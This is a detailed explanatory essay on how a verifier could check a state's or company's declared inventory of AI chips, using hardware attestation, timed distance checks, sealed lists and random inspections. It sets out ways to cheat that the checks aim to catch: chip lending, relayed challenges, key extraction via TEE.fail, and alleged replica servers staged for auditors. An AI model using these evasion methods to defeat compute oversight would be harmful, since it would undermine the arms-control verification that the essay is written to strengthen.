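
### What a genuine reply leaves open

If the full proof passes, the verifier knows that 100,000 different Nvidia chips of the stated types answered after the challenge went out, assuming nobody has extracted or forged a key. The state can no longer make up serial numbers, list a B200 as an H100, or refile an old list for chips it has since destroyed, all of which it could do with a sealed list and no outside evidence.

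The reply doesn't show who owns the chip. Intel's sample result lists the chip's model, a unique identifier, the challenge, firmware versions and certificate status, but no owner. A cloud customer can obtain an attestation from a rented GPU, and Nvidia designed the system for this use. Under a cap, the state has no reason to pad its list with rented chips, but a company that has to prove it still has its chips might well do so.

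The sample result has no field for a location either. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same criticism of Nvidia's attestation and points out that it also depends on trusting Nvidia's keys, which a rival state may not do. In the construction above, the state wrote the site into each entry itself, so the proof would still pass if all 2,500 chips listed at Site 17 replied from a military base.

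No one challenges the 30,000 chips that the state left off the list, but attestation would make an accidental discovery of one much more useful. Suppose inspectors find a running H100 in a warehouse and challenge it. The signed reply gives them the chip's identity key. Because the committed keys are in ascending order, the inspectors can make the state open either the entry for that key or the two entries between which it would appear. If those two entries are adjacent in the list, they prove that the state omitted this chip, and the state can't claim that it was one of the 100,000.

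### Silent, repaired and older chips

Some declared chips will be unable to reply because they are switched off, in storage or awaiting repair. If this is true of 2% of the example state's chips, 2,000 entries will have no signature. The state can still prove that these chips have certified keys and that the keys are all different, because it can save the certificates while the chips are running and needs a powered chip only to answer a new challenge.

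Silent entries count toward a state's total, so they don't help it stay under a cap, but they do give it chips whose location nobody has checked. An agreement could allow a limited number of silent entries, require each chip to respond in at least one of every two quarters, and send inspectors to see any that stay silent longer.

A genuine chip can also fail the check. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements in the attestation report. Nvidia warns customers in an advisory that older drivers treat this change as a mismatch, which can make the check fail. The verifier should ask for an updated driver and a second attempt before alleging fraud.

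Chips too old to attest, such as A100s, would have entries but no signed replies. A state could avoid attestation for newer chips by listing them as A100s, so inspectors have good reason to visit the chips listed as old first.

A measured fingerprint might eventually cover some chips that lack attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* identifies a GPU by small differences in its memory access times, and is aimed at consumer Blackwell cards for which Nvidia's attestation isn't available. However, the declaring party controls the computer that takes the measurements, so it may be able to record one chip's timings and replay them for another. Replay is much harder when the chip must use a secret key to answer a fresh challenge.

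### Chips lent between parties

A genuine chip can support two declarations if its owner lends it. The licence holder in the earlier example has to keep 5,000 chips but has secretly resold half of them. Attestation prevents it from inventing serial numbers for the missing 2,500, but it could still borrow 2,500 chips from a neighbouring company for the day of the check and enter their keys as its own.

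If the neighbour also has to declare its chips, the verifier can challenge both companies at the same time and set a deadline of an hour. This rules out lending the chips by driving them from one data centre to the other between two checks. But the neighbour can also lend them without moving them. Once they have signed its own challenge, it can pass them the licence holder's challenge over the internet. The two replies may be only seconds apart, so even a much shorter deadline would not reliably prevent this kind of loan.

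The verifier therefore also has to compare the keys in the two declarations, and it has to challenge both companies at the same time because companies sell chips to each other. A key that appears on one company's list in March and the other's in June may reflect a legitimate sale. But if both companies answer challenges with the same key within the same hour, they are using the same chip.

The companies can make this comparison without revealing their keys. One chooses a secret number *a* and the other a secret number *b*. They convert each key *k* into a member of a large mathematical group, written $H(k)$, of the kind used for Pedersen commitments. Each company raises the values for its own chips to its secret power and passes them to the other, which does the same with its own secret. The order makes no difference:

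$$\big(H(k)^a\big)^b = \big(H(k)^b\big)^a$$

Only a chip on both lists produces the same final value twice. The verifier looks for matches among the final values and never sees the keys. This technique is called private set intersection. Both companies must also prove in zero knowledge that they used the keys in their sealed lists and the same secret power throughout. Otherwise, colluding companies could alter the values that matched. The optional step in Provisions, the system for cryptocurrency exchanges, serves a similar purpose.

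None of these measures would detect a lender outside the agreement. The buyer of the 2,500 resold chips could, for a fee, answer challenges on the licence holder's behalf, and the chips' keys would appear on no other declaration. A distance check, which uses reply time to calculate the farthest away a chip could be, could expose the arrangement if the buyer's chips are far enough from the declared site.

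### TEE.fail and the owner of the building

All these checks assume that the secret keys stay inside the hardware. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed the *TEE.fail* attack, which undermined this assumption for the main processors in servers. They report that with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they obtained attestation keys from Intel processors whose security status was fully up to date. They also broke protections on recent AMD processors. Finally, they passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran AI workloads without the protections the attestation was supposed to guarantee.

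The GPU attestation was vulnerable because a GPU depends partly on the main processor next to it. According to Intel's documentation, the processor's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data passing between them. If an attacker can forge statements from the processor, a remote verifier can no longer tell which machine the GPU is in.

This has little effect on the count in the running example, because the attestation in the demonstration came from a real GPU. A state that used the same trick would still need 100,000 different GPUs to produce attestations for 100,000 entries, and the proof that the keys are all different would still hold. However, the processors would no longer provide any assurance about where the GPUs are or what software they are running.

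Stealing the key from a GPU itself would be more serious. Gu and colleagues say that Nvidia's system isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its connections. They consider these attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip. However, a state with 100,000 chips could accept losing quite a few while it learned how to carry them out. Each successful attack would reveal the key to one existing chip and wouldn't let the attacker certify new ones. That would hardly help a state to hide undeclared chips, but it would let a licence holder sell a chip, keep its key and continue to answer challenges for it.

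Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to prevent such attacks. Intel's advisory *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) says the new research does not change the company's position on this type of physical attack. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

This position is defensible for a cloud business, because customers choose a provider whose staff guard the building, and a provider caught tampering with machines would lose its customers. Under a chip agreement, the declaring party owns the building and employs the guards. It can work on its machines for months with specialised tools, and it may have much to gain from a false reply. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, therefore call for protection against tampering that could extend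 to attackers with the resources of a state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably circumvent verification that relies on chip features until research makes substantial progress, and that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a software update could not fix the underlying weakness in current processors, and they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The link between processor and GPU also remains a concern at Nvidia. In the summary of a conference talk, Nertney (2026), a software architect at the company, lists among the open challenges binding separate components together so that nobody can relay an attestation or substitute another device.

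Nvidia's newest systems may make the link harder to exploit. A Vera Rubin rack combines 72 GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's own CPUs in a single protected domain, so it doesn't rely on Intel or AMD for that part of the check. That doesn't establish whether the rack would resist an owner with tools and plenty of time. The new design also wouldn't make the H100s that states already have more secure.

Some operators of systems that rely on these processors have responded to TEE.fail by checking where the hardware is, or by accepting only specific processors they know are in secure buildings. Inspectors could similarly record the identities of the processors and GPUs in each rack and seal the servers. The verifier would then rely on the inspectors and their seals as well as on the chips' keys.

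## Tying a chip to a place

A chip's signed reply does not show where the chip is, so the 2,500 chips that the example state lists at Site 17 could all be replying from a military base. Chips also cannot reliably determine their own location. A satellite receiver on the circuit board would not help much, because the owner could feed it a false signal indoors.

A verifier can time the reply instead. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly can't be far away.

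### From reply time to distance

The verifier sets up a landmark server, a computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so if it travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* satisfies

$$d \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,t\,v$$

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about two thirds as fast in glass fibre, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so a reply after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the landmark, and a reply after 30 milliseconds within 3,000 km. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

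*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* treats the fibre speed as a conservative assumption. That is true for ordinary internet traffic, because cables take detours and routers add delays, but a state trying to deceive a verifier could use a chain of microwave towers instead. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light, so a chip almost 150 km away could answer within a millisecond. A verifier facing a state should therefore allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

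Distance checks are better at telling countries apart than buildings. Suppose the military base is 3 km from Site 17. Even a landmark inside Site 17 could rule out the base only if the reply came back within 0.02 milliseconds, and an ordinary server can take longer than that to process a message. Knowing the country is often enough for export controls, but under a cap, inspectors need to know which building to visit. A distance check can at best confirm that the declared building is in the right region.

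### Slow replies and relays

A chip's owner can add delay to a reply but can't remove any, so a fast reply is evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have told the server to wait. The owner of a chip in a forbidden country can delay its replies until they are consistent with any place on Earth.

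An agreement has to put the burden of proof on the owner. Each declared chip would have to answer fast enough to show that it is near its site, and a chip that failed would count as unverified, whatever the reason. For example, a licence holder might secretly resell 2,500 chips and pay the buyer to answer challenges for it. If the buyer is 3,000 km away, the round trip between the buyer and a landmark next to the declared site takes at least 20 milliseconds by radio or 30 by fibre, so a limit of 2 milliseconds would expose the arrangement.

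The check fails if a machine near the landmark can answer the timed question without the distant chip's help. Any computer can answer an ordinary "ping", for instance. Requiring the chip's signature would solve this, but signing takes time. If it took, say, 50 milliseconds, a chip next to the landmark could prove only that it was within 5,000 km, assuming signals travel at fibre speed. The verifier can't safely subtract the usual signing time, because a chip that signs 10 milliseconds faster than usual could be 1,000 km farther away than calculated.

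The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed a solution in 1993, called distance bounding, which separates the timing from the signing. Adapted to a chip, it would work like this:

1. The chip picks a string of secret random bits, say 40, and sends the landmark a commitment to them.
2. The landmark sends 40 random challenge bits, one at a time, and times each reply. If the challenge is 0, the chip returns its next secret bit. If the challenge is 1, it returns the opposite.
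3. The chip opens its commitment and signs a record of the whole exchange. The landmark doesn't time this step.

A nearby machine that doesn't know the secret bits has to guess each reply, and its chance of getting all 40 right is about one in a trillion. If it forwards the challenges to the distant chip, it has to wait for the answers to travel back, and the delay shows how far away the chip is. The chip can't send its answers early because they depend on challenges it hasn't received.

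This works only if the chip's signing key and its 40 bits stay secret. A nearby machine with a stolen key could run the entire exchange alone, so physical attacks like the one demonstrated in TEE.fail are a threat here too. Nvidia's current attestation signs one report per challenge, so Nvidia would have to add the timed rounds to the chip's firmware. Each answer would also pass through the server's main processor and network card, which would make the circle larger but wouldn't help anyone cheat.

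### Linking the circle to a sealed entry

A state can use a timed reply without revealing which site an entry names. In an illustrative construction, the landmark signs a statement containing the chip's public key and the radius *R* of the circle. The state's entry for that chip already commits to its site. On a flat map with the landmark at (*a*, *b*) and the declared site at (*x*, *y*), the state proves in zero knowledge that

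$$R^2 - (x-a)^2 - (y-b)^2 \ge 0$$

This is the same kind of proof as the one about the cap, where the state shows that a hidden number is not negative.

The result shows only that the chip and the declared site are both inside the circle. With a radius of 100 km, they could be up to 200 km apart. If the state has several sites within the circle, it can also swap chips between them without affecting the proof.

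### Finding a B200 with 169 probes

Faruk and Taylan Alpay tested network timing on rented GPUs in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*. Their first attempt, on a server in Sofia, used 30 reference points. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, enough to identify only a continent. The test rejected decoy locations such as Tokyo and New York but accepted Reykjavik. The study reports that the test rejected nine of eleven decoys, but lists only ten.

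The test of a B200 used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices at known addresses. Of the 169 probes that got a reply, one was excluded because its reported time was physically impossible for its registered location. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its provider's claimed data centre, and the test rejected all 11 decoys. The nearest probe got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 km of that probe. The 44 km is presumably the distance between the best estimate and the claimed address, not a physical limit.

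Precision depends on having a probe nearby. An older V100 GPU was farther from its nearest probe, and its circle had a radius of 298 km.

These results are encouraging for checking a cloud provider's honesty about which country it uses, but less informative about a hostile state. The decoys named in the first test are all major cities far from Sofia, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would separate Site 17 from a base 50 km away. Discarding the probe that disagrees with the others is also risky if the declaring party can register many probes of its own. A verifier would want landmarks that it runs itself, or at least ones run by operators it trusts.

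Another weakness is that the GPU itself did not respond to the timed messages. The B200's host did not respond to pings, so the probes measured how long an open network port took to respond. That locates the machine responding at the port, but the GPU could be somewhere else.

### The memory fingerprint

Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint of the GPU closes this gap. A small program makes each processing unit on the GPU read from various parts of memory and counts the clock cycles until the data arrive. The units sit at different distances from the memory, so the delays form a pattern. In a six-hour test at full load, the pattern barely changed. A typical read took about 350 cycles, and the median variation was 0.09 cycles.

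To test whether the pattern could identify a chip, the study compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. A classifier assigned all 358 processing units to the right GPU, even with differences in average speed removed. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units. The study acknowledges that this doesn't show the method can tell apart two chips of the same model, and it cites earlier research by others for that claim. A verifier would need to see a test on chips of the same model, because a state that declares 100,000 H100s would mostly have other H100s to swap in.

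The fingerprint also doesn't solve the relay problem, because measuring it is slow. A full snapshot of the B200's memory takes about 2.5 seconds, and a timed reply that slow would only place the chip within 250,000 km of a probe. The study therefore times a quick network message, measures the fingerprint separately, and hashes both results into one certificate. The hash stops anyone from changing either result later, but it doesn't prove that both came from the same machine. A computer near the probes could answer the timed messages while a GPU on another continent produced the fingerprint. Attestation has the same problem if the chip signs its report separately from the timed exchange.

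The memory pattern may be more useful for checking a chip's type. The B200 has two pieces of silicon, each with 74 processing units, and reading from the far side takes 308 cycles instead of 278. The V100 shows no such split. This could help catch a state that lists a B200 as an older chip that can't attest. As with the identity test, though, the state controls the computer that takes the measurements.

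### A second signature from the data centre

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that doesn't involve timing. It addresses the risk that a dishonest operator could promise to run a customer's software in a secure data centre but run it on a machine in its own basement, where the operator can attack the hardware. The basement machine would still produce a genuine attestation.

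Their solution adds a signed report from a second chip. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own key. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the software it loads, and the protected environment inside an Intel processor records matching hashes. Both chips sign their records, the cloud provider certifies the TPM's key, and the verifier checks that the two records agree. This is meant to stop an operator from combining a TPM report from a machine in the cloud with a processor report from a machine in the basement. Rezabek and colleagues built a version on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors.

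The scheme depends on everyone trusting the data centre as a disinterested third party. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the cloud company's concern for its reputation, which is plausible for Google and a bank. But the example state runs its own data centres, so it would also issue the certificates for the TPMs. It could certify a TPM at the military base as belonging to Site 17, and both signatures would be valid. The verifier would then have only the processor's attestation, which it already had without the scheme.

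Even an honest operator's certificate identifies who is responsible for a server but doesn't establish where the server is. If someone moves the server to another building, the TPM still has its key, and the certificate remains valid until the operator notices and revokes it.

The method could be worthwhile for the licence holder if it rents space from an independent data-centre company. That company could certify the servers when they arrive and revoke the certificates when they leave. It has other customers and less reason to lie than the licence holder. A government could still order a company on its own territory to cooperate, so the certificates would be much weaker evidence about a state than about a business. The prototype also covers only Intel processors, so a verifier would need a way to link the processor to the GPUs beside it.

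### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

Chip suppliers have begun to check where their chips are, though they have published little about how. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service that later became Fleet Intelligence. Customers would install the software themselves, and Nvidia said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that the software could indicate which country a chip was in.

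On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, neoclouds will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is as many as the example state declares, but Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service alone.

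Nvidia has given no start date and no exact method for checking locations, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays, but gives no source for this. Nvidia's own technical introduction from May 2026 covers power, temperature, faults and attestation, but does not describe measuring location.

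The service does store a location for each machine, but the customer supplies it. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* describes "compute zones", which have a location and usually represent a region or data centre. The customer assigns each machine to a zone when enrolling it, according to Nvidia's installation guide. The zone is only a statement by the owner, like the site in the example state's entries. Someone could move a GPU to another country and leave the label unchanged, and only a separate measurement or a visit would reveal the move.

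### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering whether to require location checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop buyers from diverting exported chips to China. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

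The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. They said House and Senate leaders had already approved this and that only Scott's agreement had been missing. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for the last half century.

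The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

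Both could be right, because the bill allows methods as different as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. A "company attestation" here is a firm's own statement about its chips, not a signature from the hardware. It is easy to provide but adds no protection against a false declaration. A timed exchange with a key in the chip would be much stronger but take more engineering.

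A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that location signals are the most effective and economical method, according to the Israeli outlet ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת*. Their main limitation is that they reveal smuggling only after it has happened. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require a chip to have a valid licence to run.

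### What a supplier can learn and a rival can't

Location tools are more useful to a supplier than to a rival state, because the supplier has its own sales records and can withhold future chips. If Nvidia sold 5,000 GPUs to a cloud company and 2,500 stopped reporting, Nvidia would know to ask why. The customer also has a reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, said his company would promise to use the software if that helped get its customers approved.

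Even so, a supplier can lose track of its products. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia has stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after meeting resistance to some inspections of shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the US Justice Department is investigating.

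TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını* reports that Huang presented Fleet Intelligence to the senators as a new way to detect and prevent smuggling, but said that no company could stop smuggling alone. The software can help with chips whose owners have enrolled them, but a smuggler who buys through intermediaries has no reason to install it. Nvidia can notice that those chips are missing only if it knows who was supposed to have them.

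A rival state has neither the sales records nor the power to cut off supply. Suppose China wanted to use Fleet Intelligence to check a declaration by the United States. The software runs on machines that the American owners control, and it sends its data to an American company, whose service checks whether each GPU's signature is valid. China would receive a list of results from organisations subject to US law, and it would have to trust all of them, including the party it was trying to check.

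If the United States wanted to check China's declaration in the same way, it could at least trust Nvidia's keys. But China would probably refuse, because it would have to let an American company continuously collect data on its chips, including power use and temperature, which may reveal when and how hard they are working. Even if China agreed, Chinese operators would enter the locations themselves, and chips that Nvidia never made would not appear in the system.

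A timed exchange relies on fewer people's honesty. If the chip's key is secure and the verifier controls the landmark, a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby even if its owner lies about everything else. The two states would still need to agree on where each could put its landmarks. A country as large as China or the United States would need many landmarks, because a verifier using one a few hundred kilometres from a site can't tell whether the chips are at the site or in a neighbouring province.

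## What inspectors can confirm on site

An inspector on site can confirm which building a rack is in, which a timed reply can't establish. But visits are too slow to check 100,000 chips one by one, so inspectors have to rely on a sample. A sealed declaration lets them check that sample without reading the rest of the list.

### From the sealed list to the rack

Suppose the example state has sealed 100,000 entries, each with a chip's public key, type and site. An inspection would go like this:

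1. The state publishes the signed root of its Merkle tree.
2. The state and the verifier jointly generate a random number, which selects 299 entries.
3. The state opens those entries and shows that they belong to the published root. The other 99,701 stay sealed.
4. Inspectors travel to the sites named in the opened entries.
5. At each site, the state points out the chip for each entry. The inspectors send the chip a fresh challenge and check its signed reply against the key in the entry.
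6. They attach a tag, which identifies the item, or a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened or moved it.

An inspector on site can also unplug the server's network cables, connect a laptop directly and repeat the challenge, which makes it harder for the state to relay the challenge to a chip elsewhere. A hidden radio link could still relay it, so a cautious inspector would test a few GPUs in a shielded room or in the inspectorate's own server.

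### Why the list comes first

The state has to commit to its list of chips before inspectors draw their sample. Otherwise, it could wait to learn which 299 entries they would check, fill those with real chips, and invent the other 99,701.

The state must not choose the sample either. If 1,000 of its 100,000 entries are false, it can show inspectors only true ones, and they could accept its selections for years without seeing a false entry.

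A less obvious mistake is to derive the random number from the root itself, for example by hashing it. The state can't predict the hash, but it can try as many roots as it likes before publishing one. If a random sample has a 95% chance of exposing the state, about one root in 20 gives a sample that misses every false entry. The state could find such a root in about 20 attempts, changing one salt each time, recalculating the root and checking the resulting sample, which would take a computer seconds.

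Two parties that distrust each other can instead generate the number together. After the state has published its root, the verifier picks a long random number *a* and publishes a commitment to it. The state replies with its own random number *b*, and the verifier then opens *a*. Both sides calculate

$$s = H(a \,\|\, b)$$

and use *s* to select the entries. The state chose *b* without knowing *a*, and the verifier could not change *a* after seeing *b*, so neither controlled the result. The verifier does learn the result first and could refuse to open *a* if it hoped for a different sample. The agreement should count a refusal as a used inspection.

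### Drawing an empty silo by lottery

A state acting alone has no partner to supply the other half of the random number. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Patton and Podvig (2025) designed a scheme for this situation by adapting the nuclear escrow of Philippe and colleagues to missile silos.

In one example, a state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It publishes the names and coordinates of all 300, then makes a secret list of 200 empty ones and publishes a hash of each entry. Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects an entry, and the state opens that silo so commercial satellites can photograph the inside. The random number could come from the EuroMillions lottery or from the University of Chile, which generates numbers partly from earthquake signals and Santiago's public transport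 data.

The draw takes place a day before the demonstration. Patton and Podvig estimate that removing a missile takes at least several hours, and removing the front section that holds the warheads takes several more, so they consider a day too short to empty a silo after the draw. The interval must be much shorter for chips, because a van can bring a server from another city overnight. It would be safer to draw only the site in advance and the entries once inspectors are in the building and watching the doors. The key in each entry also helps, because the state would have to bring back that particular chip rather than another H100.

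Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles, so that 50 of the 200 silos on its "empty" list are full. Each draw has a 25% chance of picking a full one. After 11 draws, or five and a half years, the state has only about a 4% chance of having escaped detection. It could remove missiles before each demonstration and put them back afterwards, but Patton and Podvig calculate that this would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which other countries would probably notice.

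Duplicates are a bigger weakness. The same state could list its 150 empty silos and repeat 50 of them to reach 200 entries. Every silo it opened would then be empty. Patton and Podvig therefore propose drawing two entries each time, revealing both, and demonstrating one. They acknowledge that this is unlikely to expose a duplicate. With 50 repeated silos, the chance is about 0.25% per draw, or 5% over ten years if the state issues a new list each time. A zero-knowledge proof that all 200 names are different, like the one for chip keys, would remove the problem.

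In the silo scheme, it is hard to leave silos off the public list of 300 because satellites can see them. Chips lack this advantage because satellites cannot identify every place that might hold a GPU.

### How many chips to check

Let a declaration have *N* entries, of which *K* are false, and let inspectors draw *n* different entries at random. The chance that they miss every false entry is

$$\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^n$$

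The approximation on the right works well when the sample is a small part of the list. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, inspectors need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-K/N)} \approx \frac{3N}{K}$$

With 100,000 entries, this gives 299 draws if 1,000 are false and about 3,000 if 100 are false. The approximation overestimates the draws needed when very few entries are false, but the exact formula still gives about 26,000 draws to find at least one of ten false entries, and 95,000 if there is only one.

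The number of entries inspectors need to check depends far more on the share that are false than on the length of the list. If 1% of the entries were false, inspectors would also need 299 draws for a list of a million chips. Sampling can therefore rule out widespread false entries with few checks, but it is impractical for ruling out a handful. After 299 clean checks, the verifier can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are false, but there could easily be 100 false entries.

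It is better to check one chip in each of 299 servers than every chip in a few servers, though the latter might save time. AI servers typically hold eight GPUs, so inspectors could check 304 chips in just 38 servers. But if the state has 125 fake servers, which account for 1,000 false entries, a sample of 38 servers has only a 32% chance of including a fake one.

Even an honest state's declaration will have some out-of-date entries, because technicians replace failed GPUs. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong this way, an honest state has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in 299 draws. Inspectors could allow two mismatches and increase the sample to about 630. That would keep the 95% chance of catching a state with 1% false entries, and the honest state would fail less than 3% of the time. Inspectors could also let the state explain a mismatch with a repair record, provided it had committed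 to the record before the draw.

### When the false entries are at a few sites

Drawing 299 chips from the whole country works equally well wherever the false entries are, but it requires a lot of travel. If the country had 40 sites with 2,500 chips each, the sample would include an average of seven or eight chips per site, and inspectors would almost certainly have to visit all 40.

Treaties usually limit the number of visits. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. If a chip agreement had the same limit, inspectors could pick 18 of the 40 sites at random and check 17 random chips at each. That comes to 306 chips, slightly more than before, but the result now depends heavily on where the state has put its 1,000 false entries.

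| Sites with false entries | False entries at each | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 95% |
| 5 | 200 | 89% |
| 2 | 500 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% |

A state that knows the rules would put all its false entries at one site. Checking more chips per visit would barely help, because 40% of that site's entries would be false and six checks there would probably find one. The difficulty is getting to that site at all, so inspectors should ask for more visits and check fewer chips on each.

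Inspectors can also draw again from all 40 sites each year. If the state leaves the false entries in place, its chance of escaping detection falls from 55% after one year to about 5% after five. Sites that inspectors have already visited must stay in the draw, or the state could move its false entries there. But five years is a long time in AI, and a verifier worried about a single training run would probably want to visit all 40 sites in the first year.

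*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* estimates that the direct costs of inspections for rules on large-scale AI training in data centres, including funding and interruptions to the facilities, would be similar to or lower than the costs that states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which also depends on ordinary commercial chips not offering a loophole.

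### From the floor back to the list

In all the draws so far, inspectors pick an entry from the list and check whether the chip exists, which is a list-to-floor check. No draw can select a chip that was omitted from the list, even if the inspectors check all 100,000 entries.

To find a chip missing from the declaration, inspectors have to pick a chip in the building, get its key from a signed reply, and ask the state either to open the matching entry or to show from its sorted list of keys that there is none. Accountants check a warehouse both from the books to the shelves and from the shelves to the books, because stock can be missing from either.

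The state in the example keeps 10,000 of its undeclared chips in extra racks at declared sites, bringing the total at those sites to 110,000. If inspectors could draw from all of them, they would have a 95% chance of finding an undeclared one in 32 draws. Suppose the extra racks are at only four sites, with 2,500 undeclared chips at each. Inspectors who visit 18 random sites and draw five chips at each would have about a 91% chance of finding an undeclared chip. Counting the chips might work as well, because each of those four sites would hold 5,000 chips where the state had declared 2,500.

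Floor-to-list checks also need a random sample, but there is no sealed list of what is on the floor to draw it from. Inspectors would have to walk through the building, number every rack and draw from those numbers. They should include racks that the operator describes as storage or network equipment, since a state hiding computing hardware would describe it that way. The check would fail if a room were locked, because inspectors could not number the racks inside. Nuclear inspectors handle a similar problem by verifying the layout of a facility as well as measuring the material in it.

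The other 20,000 undeclared chips are at eight unlisted sites, which the inspectors never visit. This kind of gap has been serious in nuclear verification. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the older IAEA system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

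The study finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, including New START and the IAEA's expanded inspections. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

### Thousands of replica servers

New START inspectors could confirm fairly easily that a silo was empty. Patton and Podvig describe how inspectors checked the silo's coordinates by satellite navigation, then looked in from a distance after the host opened the door. The United States and Russia have since suspended verification under the treaty. Visual inspection works for missiles because they are large, but a server with eight GPUs looks much like a metal box without any.

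US prosecutors allege that smugglers took advantage of this. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China: its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang, and a broker, Willy Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes.

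When Supermicro's compliance team wanted to see the servers, prosecutors say, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to be storing them. The team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If each was supposed to contain eight GPUs, that would be nearly 17,000 chips, or about a sixth of the example state's declaration.

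The US Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. The Justice Department alleges that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for the inspection. They allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then attached to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm, according to EconoTimes. The Justice Department doesn't say whether the inspectors were deceived.

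Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. A random draw would not protect a verifier whose inspector was helping the other side.

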